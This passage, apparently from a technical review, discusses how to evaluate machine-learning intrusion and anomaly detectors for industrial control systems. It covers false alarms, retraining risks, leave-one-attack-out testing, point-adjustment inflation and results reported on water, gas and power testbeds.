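A disturbed wireless link can also cause false alarms in network monitors. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes a simulation by researchers at RWTH Aachen University in which the time between packets had a standard deviation of less than 0.5 milliseconds on a wired link and more than 1.4 milliseconds on a disturbed wireless one. If the timings follow a bell curve, a detector that flags packets arriving more than 1.5 milliseconds early or late would have a false positive rate of about 0.3% or less on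 the wired link and at least 28% on the wireless one.

*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate check for lasting changes. When this check finds one, the system suspends anomaly alarms and retrains on data from the new conditions. Staff who are about to change a setting can schedule the retraining in advance. Suspending the alarms leaves a gap in monitoring, and an intruder who can cause a lasting change can create that gap on purpose. Simple range limits should therefore stay active during retraining.

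Retraining can also teach the detector that an attack is normal. Shi and colleagues tested a limited form of retraining that updated only the average and variation of the normal residuals, without changing the detectors. They updated these every hour from a 12-hour window ending an hour before the update, and paused updates while alarms were unusually frequent. Across 15 combinations of detector and dataset, the average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.751 without updates to 0.759 with updates, because large gains and losses cancelled out. GDN, a neural forecaster, improved from 0.450 to 0.785 on WADI, while GeCo fell from 0.887 to 0.518 on SWaT, which is close to chance.

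On the example tank, attack C shifts every residual by 0.1 cm and empties the tank after 400 minutes. By then, 340 of the 720 minutes in such a window would come from the attack, so the detector would treat nearly half of the shift as normal unless an alarm had paused the updates.

The average rose to 0.809 when Shi and colleagues updated only the combinations whose residuals were far above their nominal level in a typical hour. This check needs no attack labels, but it used the whole test recording, which an operator would not have in advance. It also worked poorly on a batch process, where only 5 of the 17 recommended updates helped.

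In *DAICS* (2020), a technician marks an alarm as false, and the detector then adjusts to the system's new behaviour. This assumes that the technician can recognise a harmless change. If the technician mistook an attack for one, the detector would learn to accept the attack. It seems safer to retrain only when a work order or an independent measurement explains the change, and to keep the previous version of the detector for comparison.

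### How much data, and how sensitive the settings

*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) tested how much normal data four detectors need for training: a range check called MinMax, a set of learned rules called Invariant, a neural forecaster, and TABOR, which combines a range check with models of timing and of relations between variables. On SWaT and BATADAL, all four came close to their best F1 with half the training data (three and a half days for SWaT). On WADI, F1 often dropped quickly with less data, and Invariant needed nearly all 14 days, so a longer recording might have helped.

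F1 often fell suddenly as the researchers shortened the recording, perhaps because a particular event had dropped out of it. The critical event seemed to differ between detectors, so the researchers could not recommend a length in advance. Engineers can still check whether a recording is long enough without attack labels, by training on longer and longer parts of it and counting the false alarms on the held-back block each time. If the count is still falling when they reach the full recording, it is too short.

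Attack classifiers also need many attack samples. On the gas pipeline dataset, a random forest's recall fell from 98.7% with about 48,000 attack samples to about 44% with 5,000. Three samples were enough for one attack type, probably because it used a function code that never occurs in normal traffic.

Wolsing and colleagues also ran the normal-only detectors with up to 10,000 random combinations of settings. MinMax's median F1 on SWaT was 0.80, close to its best of 0.82. TABOR's best was almost as good, at 0.79, but its median was only 0.15, because several settings had to be right at once. Published results usually give one figure per detector, so readers can't see this difference. The gap between the two medians is too large to ignore, although the medians depend partly on the ranges the researchers searched, since a wider range includes more poor settings.

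Copying settings from another plant did not solve the problem. The ten best combinations of settings from one dataset were, on average, no better on another than random ones, and their F1 was 0.18 below the best achievable. A plant without attack labels should therefore prefer a detector that works under most settings, even if another has a slightly higher best score. *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Wolsing, 2026), a dissertation that includes these experiments, also favours simple detectors and finds that combining several can reduce false positives.

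### What an alarm tells the operator

Once an alarm sounds, someone has to find out what caused it. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025), 18 practitioners described their work with alarms, and many struggled more with this diagnosis than with detection.

An attack classifier can name the type of attack if its training labels include types. An operator who sees the label "constant false level reading", for example, knows to check the tank by eye. But a classifier can only assign types that appear in its training labels. On the example tank, the decision tree that uses the change in level also catches attack B, but would report it as attack A. The operator would then look for a reading of 120 cm and find an ordinary reading of 60 cm.

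A detector trained only on normal data can at best point to the sensor or actuator that deviates most. In a 2024 study, Fung and colleagues tested this on attacks and simulated manipulations that the detectors had caught. The manipulated component had the largest error in 24% to 39% of cases for three neural forecasters, and in 8% and 18% for the two statistical detectors. One reason is that an attack's effects spread. In one SWaT attack, the falsified chemical sensor did not raise the total error enough to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted and their readings looked abnormal too.

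Longer lists help somewhat. For the neural forecasters, a list of the ten components with the largest errors omitted the manipulated one in 28% to 34% of cases. The seven practitioners rated the usefulness of a ten-item list at 2.9 out of 5 if it omitted the manipulated component 20% of the time, and at 1.6 if it did so 40% of the time. The forecasters' omission rates fall between these two, so operators would probably find their lists only slightly useful. Detectors that learn physical equations may do better, since engineers correctly interpreted most of GeCo's alarms.

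Even an alarm that points to the right place does not show whether the cause is an attack or a fault. A frozen level reading, for example, may come from an intruder or a broken sensor. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports that two rule-based detectors raised no false alarms during normal operation of SWaT but could not tell attacks from faults. The paper does not count an alarm caused by a natural fault as false. That is reasonable for a plant operator, who needs to know about the broken sensor anyway, but a security team would still have to rule out an intruder.

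### Why automatic shutdown can be unsafe

An automatic response would save time, but stopping a process can itself do harm. If a false alarm makes software stop the example tank's pump when the level is 40 cm, the tank will be empty 40 minutes later, as in attack A. Leaving the pump on isn't safe for long either, because the tank would eventually overflow, as in attack B.

Suppose a detector raises one false alarm a month and catches the year's single attack. Shutting down automatically at every alarm would then cause 12 unnecessary outages to stop one attack, so it would be worthwhile only if the attack did more than 12 times as much harm as an outage. An intruder who learned how to trigger the alarm could also shut the plant down without tampering with the process.

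A detector trained on a record with no normal restarts may also raise another alarm while the plant is restarting after the first. Blakely divided his real plant's record into 2,796 segments, none of which was a startup or a shutdown.

Researchers are nevertheless automating the response. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden that chooses whether to reset computers or water tank processes based on six packet counts. A reset can briefly interrupt operations, and the researchers have left operational safety to future work.

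Waiting for a person to act on an alarm is also risky. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, security staff at the US retailer Target had disabled a tool's automatic deletion of malicious files before the company's 2013 breach. The tool detected the malware, but staff ignored the alarm. A compromise is to automate only actions that are harmless when the alarm is false, such as blocking a remote connection that the process does not need. On the tank, a separate float switch could stop the pump just below the rim, regardless of the detector's output.

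## Testing on attack types withheld from training

Researchers can simulate an unknown attack by leaving a known attack type out of training and then testing the detector on it. Most published figures for attack classifiers come from an easier test. Wolsing lists inadequate evaluation as one of five problems that hold back research on industrial detectors.

### What a random split measures

Researchers usually shuffle a labelled dataset, train the classifier on 80% of the samples and test it on the other 20%. Wolsing and colleagues point out that on the gas pipeline dataset, this leaves about 48,000 attack samples in the training data, or nearly 1,400 for each of the 35 attack types. The attacks in the test data are therefore new samples of types the classifier was trained on.

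On the example tank, a random split would put 80 of attack A's 100 minutes in the training set and 20 in the test set, all with a reading of 120 cm. A classifier that had only memorised the number 120 would score 100% recall, but that score wouldn't show whether it detects attack B or C. Repeating the test with other random splits doesn't help, because every split contains the same mix of attacks.

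Kus and colleagues argue that researchers who split their data at random assume the future will resemble the training data. That assumption is reasonable for recognising photographs but not for detecting attacks, because attackers keep changing their methods.

### The leave-one-attack-out test

A leave-one-attack-out test removes this assumption, at the cost of training the classifier many times.

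1. Sort the recorded attacks into groups according to what they do to the process or the network.
2. Remove one group from the training data, and from any data used to choose the classifier's settings.
3. Train a new classifier on normal data and the remaining groups.
4. Use held-back normal data to reset the threshold for the chosen false positive rate.
5. Measure recall on the removed group.
6. Put the group back, remove the next one, and repeat steps 2 to 5 until every group has had a turn.
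7. Repeat everything with several seeds, the numbers that determine which samples the software draws and how the classifier starts out.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran this test on computer-network traffic with four classifiers, six attack groups and five seeds, which meant training each classifier 30 times. The whole main experiment, including this test, took 76 minutes on one graphics card, so computing time is not a good reason to skip the test.

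Step 4 matters because a classifier's scores shift when its training data change. Kus and colleagues did not include such a step. When they trained their random forest on single attack categories, its false positive rate fell from 0.2% to almost zero. The forest had become less likely to raise any alarm, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the recall it lost on other attacks.

The engineer should also measure recall on each group after training on that group. If a classifier catches 30% of the attacks in a group when it is withheld and 99% after training on it, the low recall was due to novelty. If it still catches only 35% after training, the low recall has another cause.

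The number of distinct attacks limits how precisely the test can measure a detection rate. If a group contains five recorded attacks and the detector catches all five, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. Thousands of samples from the same five attacks would do little to reduce this uncertainty. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests detectors for attacks on websites, bases its main results on the three attack families with at least 1,000 withheld test attacks each and treats four smaller families as case studies.

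### Training on one attack type

Kus and colleagues also train the classifier on normal data and a single attack type, then test it on all the others. This helps to explain the leave-one-attack-out results by showing which attack types help a classifier detect which others. For example, the random forest caught 55.0% of a more complex category of false readings when the only attacks in its training data were the pipeline's crude false readings. It caught 55.8% when trained on everything except the complex category, so the other five categories added almost nothing.

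The table shows the results of both tests for the example tank. The decision tree uses only the change in level over one minute, which is 1 cm in normal operation, 0 cm in attacks A and B, and 0.9 or 1.1 cm in attack C. The tree places each threshold halfway between the normal and attack values. Bold figures are for attacks absent from training.

| Attacks in training | Recall on A | Recall on B | Recall on C |
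|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | **100%** | 100% | 100% |
| A and C | 100% | **100%** | 100% |
| A and B | 100% | 100% | **0%** |
| A only | 100% | **100%** | **0%** |
| B only | **100%** | 100% | **0%** |
| C only | **100%** | **100%** | 100% |

Suppose the recording contains 500 minutes of attack A, 400 of B and 100 of C, which is slow drift. In the leave-one-attack-out rows, where each attack is withheld once, the tree's recall over those 1,000 minutes is 90%, even though it misses slow drift completely. Neither this average nor the 67% obtained by giving each attack type equal weight shows that failure.

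The same thing happens with real data. One of Zaro's classifiers, the boosted-tree program XGBoost, caught 70% of withheld attack samples overall, but its average recall across groups was only 40%, because it happened to catch the two largest groups. Its recall on single groups ranged from 4% to 100%. A test report should therefore give recall for every withheld group.

### Groups that overlap

A withheld attack type is new to the classifier only if nothing similar stays in the training data. The tank's attacks A and B both freeze the reading, so a tree trained on one can already recognise the other. Zaro's four classifiers caught every sample of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target, without having trained on them. However, the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks, and he considers the resemblance a plausible explanation for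 the result. Such overlap does not always help in both directions, since the two neural networks caught only 4% of the ordinary attacks when he withheld those instead.

Withholding a broad group of attacks from training is a harder test than withholding a narrow one. For one category of pipeline attacks, Kus and colleagues found that recall fell only slightly when they withheld some of its types one at a time, but fell almost to zero when they withheld the whole category.

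Engineers should group the attacks before seeing any results, for example by which component the attacker manipulates and how. If they later merged groups because training on one helped the classifier detect the other, they would guarantee a poor score, since any attack that the classifier could recognise from a related one would no longer count as withheld.

### Copies and neighbouring samples

Exact copies of records are common in network data. Zaro found that 18% of his 2.1 million records duplicated another record with the same label. He removed the copies before splitting the data. In process data, nearly identical seconds within one recording have a similar effect.

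A leave-one-attack-out test keeps copies of the withheld attack out of training, but it doesn't keep out near-copies of the normal test samples. For all but one of their detectors, Ozbek and colleagues assigned SWaT samples at random, 70% to training and 30% to validation and testing, and they acknowledge that this separates neighbouring moments. A normal test sample then has a 91% chance that the sample just before or just after it is in the training portion, so the measured false positive rate will be too low.

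Holding back whole blocks of time, as when setting a threshold, avoids this. Everything from one attack should likewise stay on the same side of the split. *Escalate or Close* splits one of its datasets by the malicious content of each attack, so the same content never appears in two parts.

### Splits that ignore time

A random split also lets a detector train on data from after the test period, which no detector can do in real use. Zaro repeated his tests on three classifiers, training on the earliest 70% of each group and testing on the latest 30%. The false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Average recall on withheld groups fell from 76% to 70% for the random forest, from 40% to 37% for XGBoost and from 26% to 18% for a neural network.

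These changes are moderate, but the recordings covered only five days. The difference can be far larger at a plant that changes more between training and testing, as with SWaT's later data, where false positive rates were 78% to 80%.

### Results that depend on the seed

Detection of a withheld attack can vary widely with the random seed, so a single run can be badly misleading. With two of the five seeds, Zaro's random forest caught 81% to 85% of withheld port scans, in which an intruder probes a computer for open services. With the other three, it caught 23% to 26%. The average, 48%, was not close to any of the five results. A transformer caught 88% of one withheld group of attacks with one seed and none with the other four.

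Such swings are to be expected. Training fixes the boundary near the known attacks, but small chance differences in sampling can determine which side of it an unfamiliar attack falls on. How well any one deployed classifier detects unfamiliar attacks therefore depends partly on chance.

Researchers who run several seeds and publish only the best one also inflate their results. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) measured this effect by generating meaningless anomaly scores for 250 recordings, each with a single anomaly, and counting how often they reached at least 90% of the best AUROC among six real detectors. One attempt did so on 4% of the recordings, and the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. The area under the precision-recall curve was much harder to inflate, with 2% for one attempt and 8% for the best of 41. For meaningless scores, that area stays close to the share of anomalous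 samples, which was typically 0.34%.

### Good scores with hardly any recall

In Zaro's tests, XGBoost also had a good AUROC on withheld port scans (0.949) but no usable threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 10% of the samples.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose 10% of the attack samples score higher than every normal sample, and the other 90% score higher than 94% of normal samples. The AUROC is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.94, or about 0.95. To catch that 90%, the operator would need to accept a false positive rate of about 6%, or more than 5,000 false alarms a day at one decision a second.

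F1 can also mislead if researchers calculate it separately for normal and attack samples, then average the two scores weighted by class size. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a weighted F1 above 0.97 in a test where the classifiers detected none of the 159 samples from two withheld attack families. Normal traffic made up 99.9% of the test data, so the attacks barely affected the average. The paper presents this result as a warning. Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids both problems, provided the operator could tolerate that rate.

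### Point adjustment

Many studies of detectors trained only on normal data apply point adjustment to the detector's output before scoring it. If the detector flags at least one moment of an attack, the researchers count every moment of that attack as flagged. They leave normal periods unchanged.

*Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) argues that at a plant it matters whether the detector caught the event, and that it matters little how many times the score crossed the threshold. This is reasonable, because one alarm is enough to send an operator to the tank.

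The trouble is that the adjustment multiplies successes without multiplying mistakes. Suppose a program ignores the sensors and flags 1% of all seconds at random. In a ten-minute attack, the chance that it flags at least one of the 600 seconds is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

so its adjusted recall is 99.8%. If 12% of the test data are attacks, as in Ozbek and colleagues' version of SWaT, its adjusted precision is

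0.12 × 0.998 / (0.12 × 0.998 + 0.88 × 0.01) ≈ 93%

and its F1 is 0.96. Without the adjustment, the same program has an F1 of about 0.02.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) found the same effect in practice. Random anomaly scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, matching or beating the best published detectors. Their unadjusted F1 was only 0.216 and 0.109, and a program that flags every sample does about as well by that measure. An adjusted F1 on these datasets is therefore nearly worthless as evidence unless the result for random scores is reported beside it. *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (Sarfraz et al., 2024) includes a random baseline for that reason.

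*Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) describes several fixes. One, which Kim and colleagues proposed, gives credit for the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the random program would need to flag 120 seconds of a ten-minute attack, but it flags six on average. Another requires the detector to flag the attack within a set time after it begins.

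For a plant, the time limit seems the better choice, because an operator wants an alarm at the start of an attack. With a minimum coverage of 20%, nearly all the attacks that SIMPLE's Gradient check catches would not count as detected, because the check reacts mainly to the jump at an attack's start or end.

Counting attacks caught and false alarms separately is simpler still, as Wolsing and colleagues did when they compared GeCo with SIMPLE. By that count, the random program is clearly a poor detector, because it catches nearly every attack but raises about 860 false alarms a day.

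*Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports a point-adjusted F1, along with the plain F1 and a third measure that covers every value of K from 0 to 100.

### Attack labels in "unsupervised" detectors

A detector trained only on normal data still needs a leave-one-attack-out test if attack labels influenced its threshold or settings, as they often did in published work. Otherwise, every attack should already be unknown to it, and the test may be unnecessary.

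Labels most often enter the evaluation of unsupervised detectors through the choice of threshold. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) recommends giving each detector the threshold that maximises its F1 score, which requires the test data's labels. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) uses labels to search for the best threshold in up to 20 steps, and says that realistic selection without labels is outside its scope.

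One reason to set each detector's threshold using labels is to compare how well detectors separate attacks from normal data, without penalising any for a poorly chosen threshold. But an operator without labels can't set the threshold this way, and detectors differ greatly in how well they work with a threshold set from normal data.

Using labelled attacks to set the threshold can also hide a detector's weakness against new attacks. During attacks A and B on the example tank, the residual settles at 1 cm in size, far outside its normal variation. An engineer who sets the limit for the forecast detector that judges each residual separately by maximising F1 on those two attacks will choose a value just below 1 cm, say 0.95 cm, because it catches both with almost no false alarms. Attack C would then trigger an alarm about once in 65 days. With the earlier limit of 0.66 cm, based only on normal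 residuals, the alarm comes after about 390 minutes. The detector trained on normal data alone in both cases, but the engineer fitted the higher limit to known attacks.

Choosing model settings leaves more room for such fitting than choosing a single threshold. Ozbek and colleagues tried 426 configurations of their autoencoder and 216 of their LSTM autoencoder, and chose among them by F1 on labelled validation data. They left most of the other nine detectors at or near their default settings. On clean data, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 was only 0.005 higher than that of LOF, which had no such search. The experiment can't show how much of that small lead comes from the method and how much from the labels. For a detector as sensitive to its settings as TABOR, choosing them with labels could account for most of any lead over other detectors.

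Tuning with attack labels doesn't guarantee good results on every attack. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) tested five detectors, which it calls unsupervised, on the network protocol used to control heating and ventilation in many buildings. It ranked their tuned settings by validation F1, a score that requires attack labels. The isolation forest came second with 0.73, but it caught 0.36% of the attack samples in one of the six attack datasets.

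Some detectors described as unsupervised still depend on labels. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) acknowledges that its "unsupervised" detectors are "not truly unsupervised", because the study used labels to remove anomalies from the training data and to guide the choice of settings. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a detector tested on SWaT, avoids this problem by taking its threshold from the 99th percentile of validation scores and using no point adjustment. Its results may look worse than those of a detector with a label-tuned threshold, even if it would work better in a plant.

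A fair comparison between an attack classifier and a normal-only detector sets both thresholds on the same normal data and excludes the same attack types from the data used to choose any settings. *Escalate or Close* follows this rule when setting thresholds and recalibrating scores.

However, withholding an attack type does not make it new to a pretrained model. The developer's training data may have included it, and developers do not document those data in full. In that case, withholding the attack only keeps it from influencing the engineer's own adjustments. A better test for these models would use attacks that first appeared after the developer finished collecting data.

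## Test results from industrial plants, power grids and vehicles

In 2022, Kus and colleagues ran the leave-one-attack-out test on network traffic from a small gas pipeline. Their three attack classifiers lost nearly all their recall on some attacks withheld from training and almost none on others. The loss depended mostly on which part of a message the attack altered and whether any attack still in the training data altered the same part.

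### Withheld attacks on a gas pipeline

The pipeline has one pressure sensor, a pump and a solenoid valve, and a controller regulates the pressure. Its dataset contains 274,628 network packets, about 22% of which belong to attacks. The attacks are of 35 types in seven categories. Kus and colleagues took a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and an LSTM from earlier research. They removed one attack category at a time from the training data and measured how many of that category's packets each classifier still flagged. The table shows some of the results.

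| Category | What the attacker sends | Types | Recall without training on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crude false readings | 4 | 16 to 52 points lower than with training |
| 2 | More complex false readings | 7 | Random forest 55.8%, SVM 39.6% |
| 3 | Commands that change a device's state | 5 | LSTM 6.3%, down from 90.3% |
| 4 | Commands that change a parameter | 12 | Random forest 2.2%, down from 97.8% |
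| 5 | Abnormal function codes | 3 | Random forest 100%, LSTM 99.9%, SVM 54.1% |
| 6 | Messages with invalid checksums, to overload a device | 1 | Random forest and LSTM below 30% |
| 7 | Scans for devices and their functions | 3 | SVM 28.4% |

A category 4 attack sends an ordinary-looking command with a wrong value, such as a false set point. If no attack in the training data changes that value in a similar way, nothing in training leads the random forest to use it, and the rest of the packet looks normal. Attack types in this category come in pairs that alter the same parameter, so withholding one type at a time left a similar attack in the training data and reduced detection only slightly.

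Category 5 was barely new to the classifiers, because the category 7 scans, which stayed in the training data, also use abnormal function codes. By contrast, two of the classifiers missed more than 70% of the category 6 packets, even though a one-line rule can detect their invalid checksums. This was presumably because no other category had trained them to use the checksum.

The paper's abstract quotes recall of 3.2% to 14.7% for some types of attack, but the forest's recall on category 4 was lower, at 2.2%, and many of the other results were far higher. Precision did not reveal the low recall, because it is calculated only from alarms and a missed attack produces none. It fell by at most 1.6 points for the LSTM and rose slightly for the other two.

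Kus and colleagues then trained each classifier on normal traffic and a single attack category. Recall on the other six categories was mostly low. Training on either kind of false reading helped detect the other (an LSTM trained on category 2 caught 76.6% of category 1), and the same was true of function-code attacks and scans. Within category 3, training on one attack type gave almost no help in detecting the others. Collecting more attack types therefore helps little unless the new ones disturb something the old ones did not.

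Three classifiers tested on one dataset provide limited evidence. The researchers wanted to include more detectors and contacted the teams behind four recent publications, but the only reply was negative. They also tried to rebuild those detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published results.

More importantly for choosing between the two kinds, the study included no normal-only detector. It therefore shows a weakness of labelled-attack detectors, but not that normal-only detectors do better. A normal-only detector might also do badly on category 4, for example if the pipeline's operators often change the set point themselves.

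Kus and colleagues do note that detectors trained only on normal data generally perform worse and raise more false alarms. They cite *Behaviour-Based Attack Detection and Classification in Cyber Physical Systems Using Machine Learning* (2016), in which Junejo and Goh trained a supervised method on a water treatment testbed. Junejo and Goh said they chose a supervised method because earlier unsupervised ones missed many attacks or raised many false alarms, and they reported high precision and recall for their own. But their method also identifies the type of each attack, which it can do only for types it was trained on, so their good results apply to known attacks. The unsupervised detectors they criticised are also now more than ten years old.

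### From gas to water and back

A plant without labels might borrow a classifier from another plant. Wang (2026), in *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tested this between a gas pipeline and a water storage tank. In each of four tasks, the classifiers trained on normal traffic and one attack category from one system, and Wang tested them on normal traffic and a different category from the other. He compared five ordinary classifiers with a method that adapts to the new plant. (SMRI below is another category of false readings.)

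| Training attack → test attack | Ordinary classifiers, accuracy | Ordinary classifiers, F1 | Adapted method, accuracy and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, gas → crude false readings, water | 0.34 to 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.41 | 0.85, 0.86 |
| SMRI, gas → parameter commands, water | 0.37 to 0.55 | 0.23 to 0.51 | 0.87, 0.84 |
| Denial of service, water → crude false readings, gas | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.46 | 0.84, 0.85 |
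| SMRI, water → parameter commands, gas | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.81, 0.80 |

The ordinary classifiers were close to useless. In the last task, the SVM had an accuracy of 0.49 and an F1 of 0.09, which implies that correctly flagged attacks made up only about 2.5% of the test samples. Nearly all of its correct classifications were therefore of normal traffic.

Wang changed the plant and the attack at the same time, so it is unclear how much the new attack contributed to these failures. Testing the same attack in a new plant and, separately, a new attack in the same plant would distinguish their effects.

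The adapted method first uses PCA to compress the data from each system to the same number of features. It then clusters each system's samples, matches every cluster from the new plant with the nearest one from the old plant, and learns a projection that moves matched samples closer together. Finally, it trains a classifier on the old plant's projected, labelled samples and applies it to the new plant's traffic. The matching evidently worked on these four tasks, and on two of them Wang found that the clustering step alone raised accuracy by up to 26%. However, two clusters can be close by accident, because the main direction of variation in gas data need not be related to the main direction in water data.

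However, the method's training data includes unlabelled traffic from the new plant, and that traffic contains the attack it has to detect. This is reasonable for an engineer who suspects that an intruder is already in the recordings, but it does not test detection of an attack that begins after training. If the recordings include a clean stretch, the engineer could also train a normal-only detector on it, but Wang's comparison does not include such a detector.

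### Normal-only detectors on three water and power testbeds

Every attack in SWaT, WADI and HAI is unknown to a detector that trained only on normal operation. Wolsing and colleagues ran six such detectors on all three datasets for their GeCo paper. They reported precision and recall per sample but no false positive rates. These can be worked out from the share π of attack samples in the test recording, since with precision P and recall R

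false positive rate = R × π × (1 − P) / [P × (1 − π)]

*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives π as 12.1% for SWaT, 5.8% for WADI and 4.0% for HAI. On SWaT, GeCo has a precision of 94.8% and a recall of 79.0%, which gives a calculated false positive rate of 0.6%. Each cell below shows recall, then the calculated false positive rate.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
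|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo (learned equations) | 79%, 0.6% | 32%, 0.2% | 56%, 0.8% |
| SIMPLE (four simple checks) | 87%, 5.0% | 44%, 1.9% | 40%, 0.2% |
| TABOR (timing and relations) | 75%, 2.3% | 44%, 11% | 45%, 37% |
| Invariant (learned rules) | 69%, 0.3% | 22%, 0.1% | 9%, 0.1% |
| Neural forecaster | 11%, 1.9% | 13%, 1.0% | 5%, 2.1% |
| PASAD (distance from past patterns) | 72%, 21% | 24%, 7.5% | 13%, 16% |

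The calculated HAI rates are rough because they are almost proportional to the attack share, which comes from a release with more variables than the 2021 one.

On some datasets, TABOR and PASAD have false positive rates too high for any control room to use them. GeCo's rates are much lower, and even these partly reflect how the data was labelled. Its 0.2% rate on WADI amounts to about four minutes of wrongly flagged seconds in two days, yet Wolsing and colleagues counted no false alarms. They ignored any alarm within 60 seconds of an attack, since the process may still be disturbed, so those four minutes must come from alarms around real attacks.

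Invariant has a lower false positive rate than GeCo on SWaT, but it would annoy operators far more because it raised 182 separate false alarms, compared with GeCo's four. Invariant's 0.3% false positive rate comes to roughly 1,050 seconds, so its false alarms lasted less than six seconds each on average.

Recall per sample also makes some detectors look worse than they would to an operator. GeCo flagged only 32% of WADI's attack seconds but raised an alarm during 11 of the 14 attacks.

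Wolsing and colleagues tested GeCo on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. They kept GeCo's default settings and trained it on 5.5 hours of normal data. The test contained five attacks, three of them designed to be stealthy. GeCo detected all five immediately and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a 6.7-hour test with five attacks is too small to establish a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

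### Which attacks escape

GeCo missed three attacks on WADI, five on HAI and five or six on SWaT (five are implied by the paper's table, six are given in its text). The other five detectors together caught only five of these. The remaining eight or nine got past all six, although the detectors work in very different ways. At least one of the five catches was not a real success, because Invariant and the neural forecaster raised an alarm on the first WADI attack only at the end, when the plant was already settling down again.

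So many shared misses suggest that some attacks leave too little trace in the recorded variables for a different model to help much. Wolsing and colleagues note that earlier work describes some attacks in these datasets as undetectable.

Other attacks escape one detector but not another. *Poster* (2026), a short paper on matching detectors to threats, sorted the attacks in the WDT water dataset by the attacker's technique and found that detection performance varied with the technique. The attacks were hard to sort because most descriptions fitted several techniques. The physical breakdown of a pump, for instance, fits both denial of control and loss of view. An operator who worries about one technique should still ask for recall on that technique, since a dataset's average depends on which attacks its creators staged.

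Small manipulations escape for a statistical reason. Suppose an attack shifts every residual by a fraction d of its normal standard deviation. The average of n independent residuals varies less than a single one, by a factor of √n, so the shift stands out by three standard deviations when

n = (3/d)²

A detector needs nine readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation, 36 for half a standard deviation, and 900 for a tenth, which is 15 minutes at one reading a second. SWaT's attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, so some would be over by then. A detector that averages only the last 60 residuals cannot reliably catch a shift much below 0.39 standard deviations, however long the attack lasts.

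Slow manipulations escape detection for the same reason, since each step is only a very small shift. Giving the detector a longer memory would help, but only while its forecast stays accurate. Over several hours, normal operation may drift as much as the attack does.

In one SWaT attack, the attacker kept a pump switched off. GeCo's individual residuals gave no clear sign of this, but their cumulative sum, which carries past residuals forward, crossed the limit.

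Kreso and colleagues found a similar difference between detectors with and without memory. PCA, which has no memory, had a precision of 85% on SWaT but a recall of 53%. They attributed the low recall to attacks that develop gradually. Their linear model and the transformer TranAD both reached a recall of 77%. The best recall on WADI was 51%.

They set their model's threshold for a false positive rate of 1% on attack-free data. By the same calculation as before, its actual rate was about 1.0% on SWaT and 0.8% on WADI. Both rates are close to the target, whereas four other detectors far exceeded the same target on SWaT in Shi and colleagues' test. The difference may come from the model, the choice of variables or how each team prepared the recordings. An engineer should check the false positive rate on new data from the plant before relying on it to stay near the target.

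On one stealthy SWaT attack, which manipulated water levels in several stages, the linear model raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, TranAD after 88 and another neural detector, USAD, after 112.5. The gap of about 45 seconds between the linear model and TranAD would make no practical difference on the example tank, where the water rises 1 cm a minute, but it could matter in other processes.

### Both kinds on the same water data

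A direct comparison has to train the classifier on some of the attacks and test both kinds of detector on the rest. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, did this on five datasets, including SWaT and WADI. They trained classifiers on the first half of each labelled recording and normal-only detectors on a separate normal recording. A third group of fully unsupervised methods used no labels. They tested all three groups on the second half of each labelled recording, which contained 14 attacks for SWaT and six for WADI.

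Zhong and colleagues averaged six measures over the five datasets.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| STAND, their own classifier | 54.7 |
| LSTM, the best method without attack labels | 47.1 |
| PCA, fully unsupervised | 44.3 |
| Supervised methods, group average | 43.7 |
| Normal-only detectors, group average | 39.3 |
| Fully unsupervised methods, group average | 32.1 |

Labels clearly helped on average, but PCA, a century-old method which uses no labels, scored slightly higher than the average supervised method. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice between supervised and unsupervised methods.

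STAND's lead should also be discounted somewhat. It is an LSTM that reads each stretch of data forwards and backwards, so it can use later readings to classify a given second. This works for investigating old records, but a live monitor has no later readings and would need the forward-only version, which the researchers tested separately. For F1, one of the six measures, they also gave every method the threshold that worked best on the test data, which no operator could do.

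Splitting the data by time is fairer than splitting it at random, but it doesn't withhold attack types, so some of SWaT's 14 later attacks may closely resemble the 21 that the classifiers trained on. The comparison supports using labels where future attacks are likely to resemble past ones, but it doesn't show whether labels help against attacks unlike those in training.

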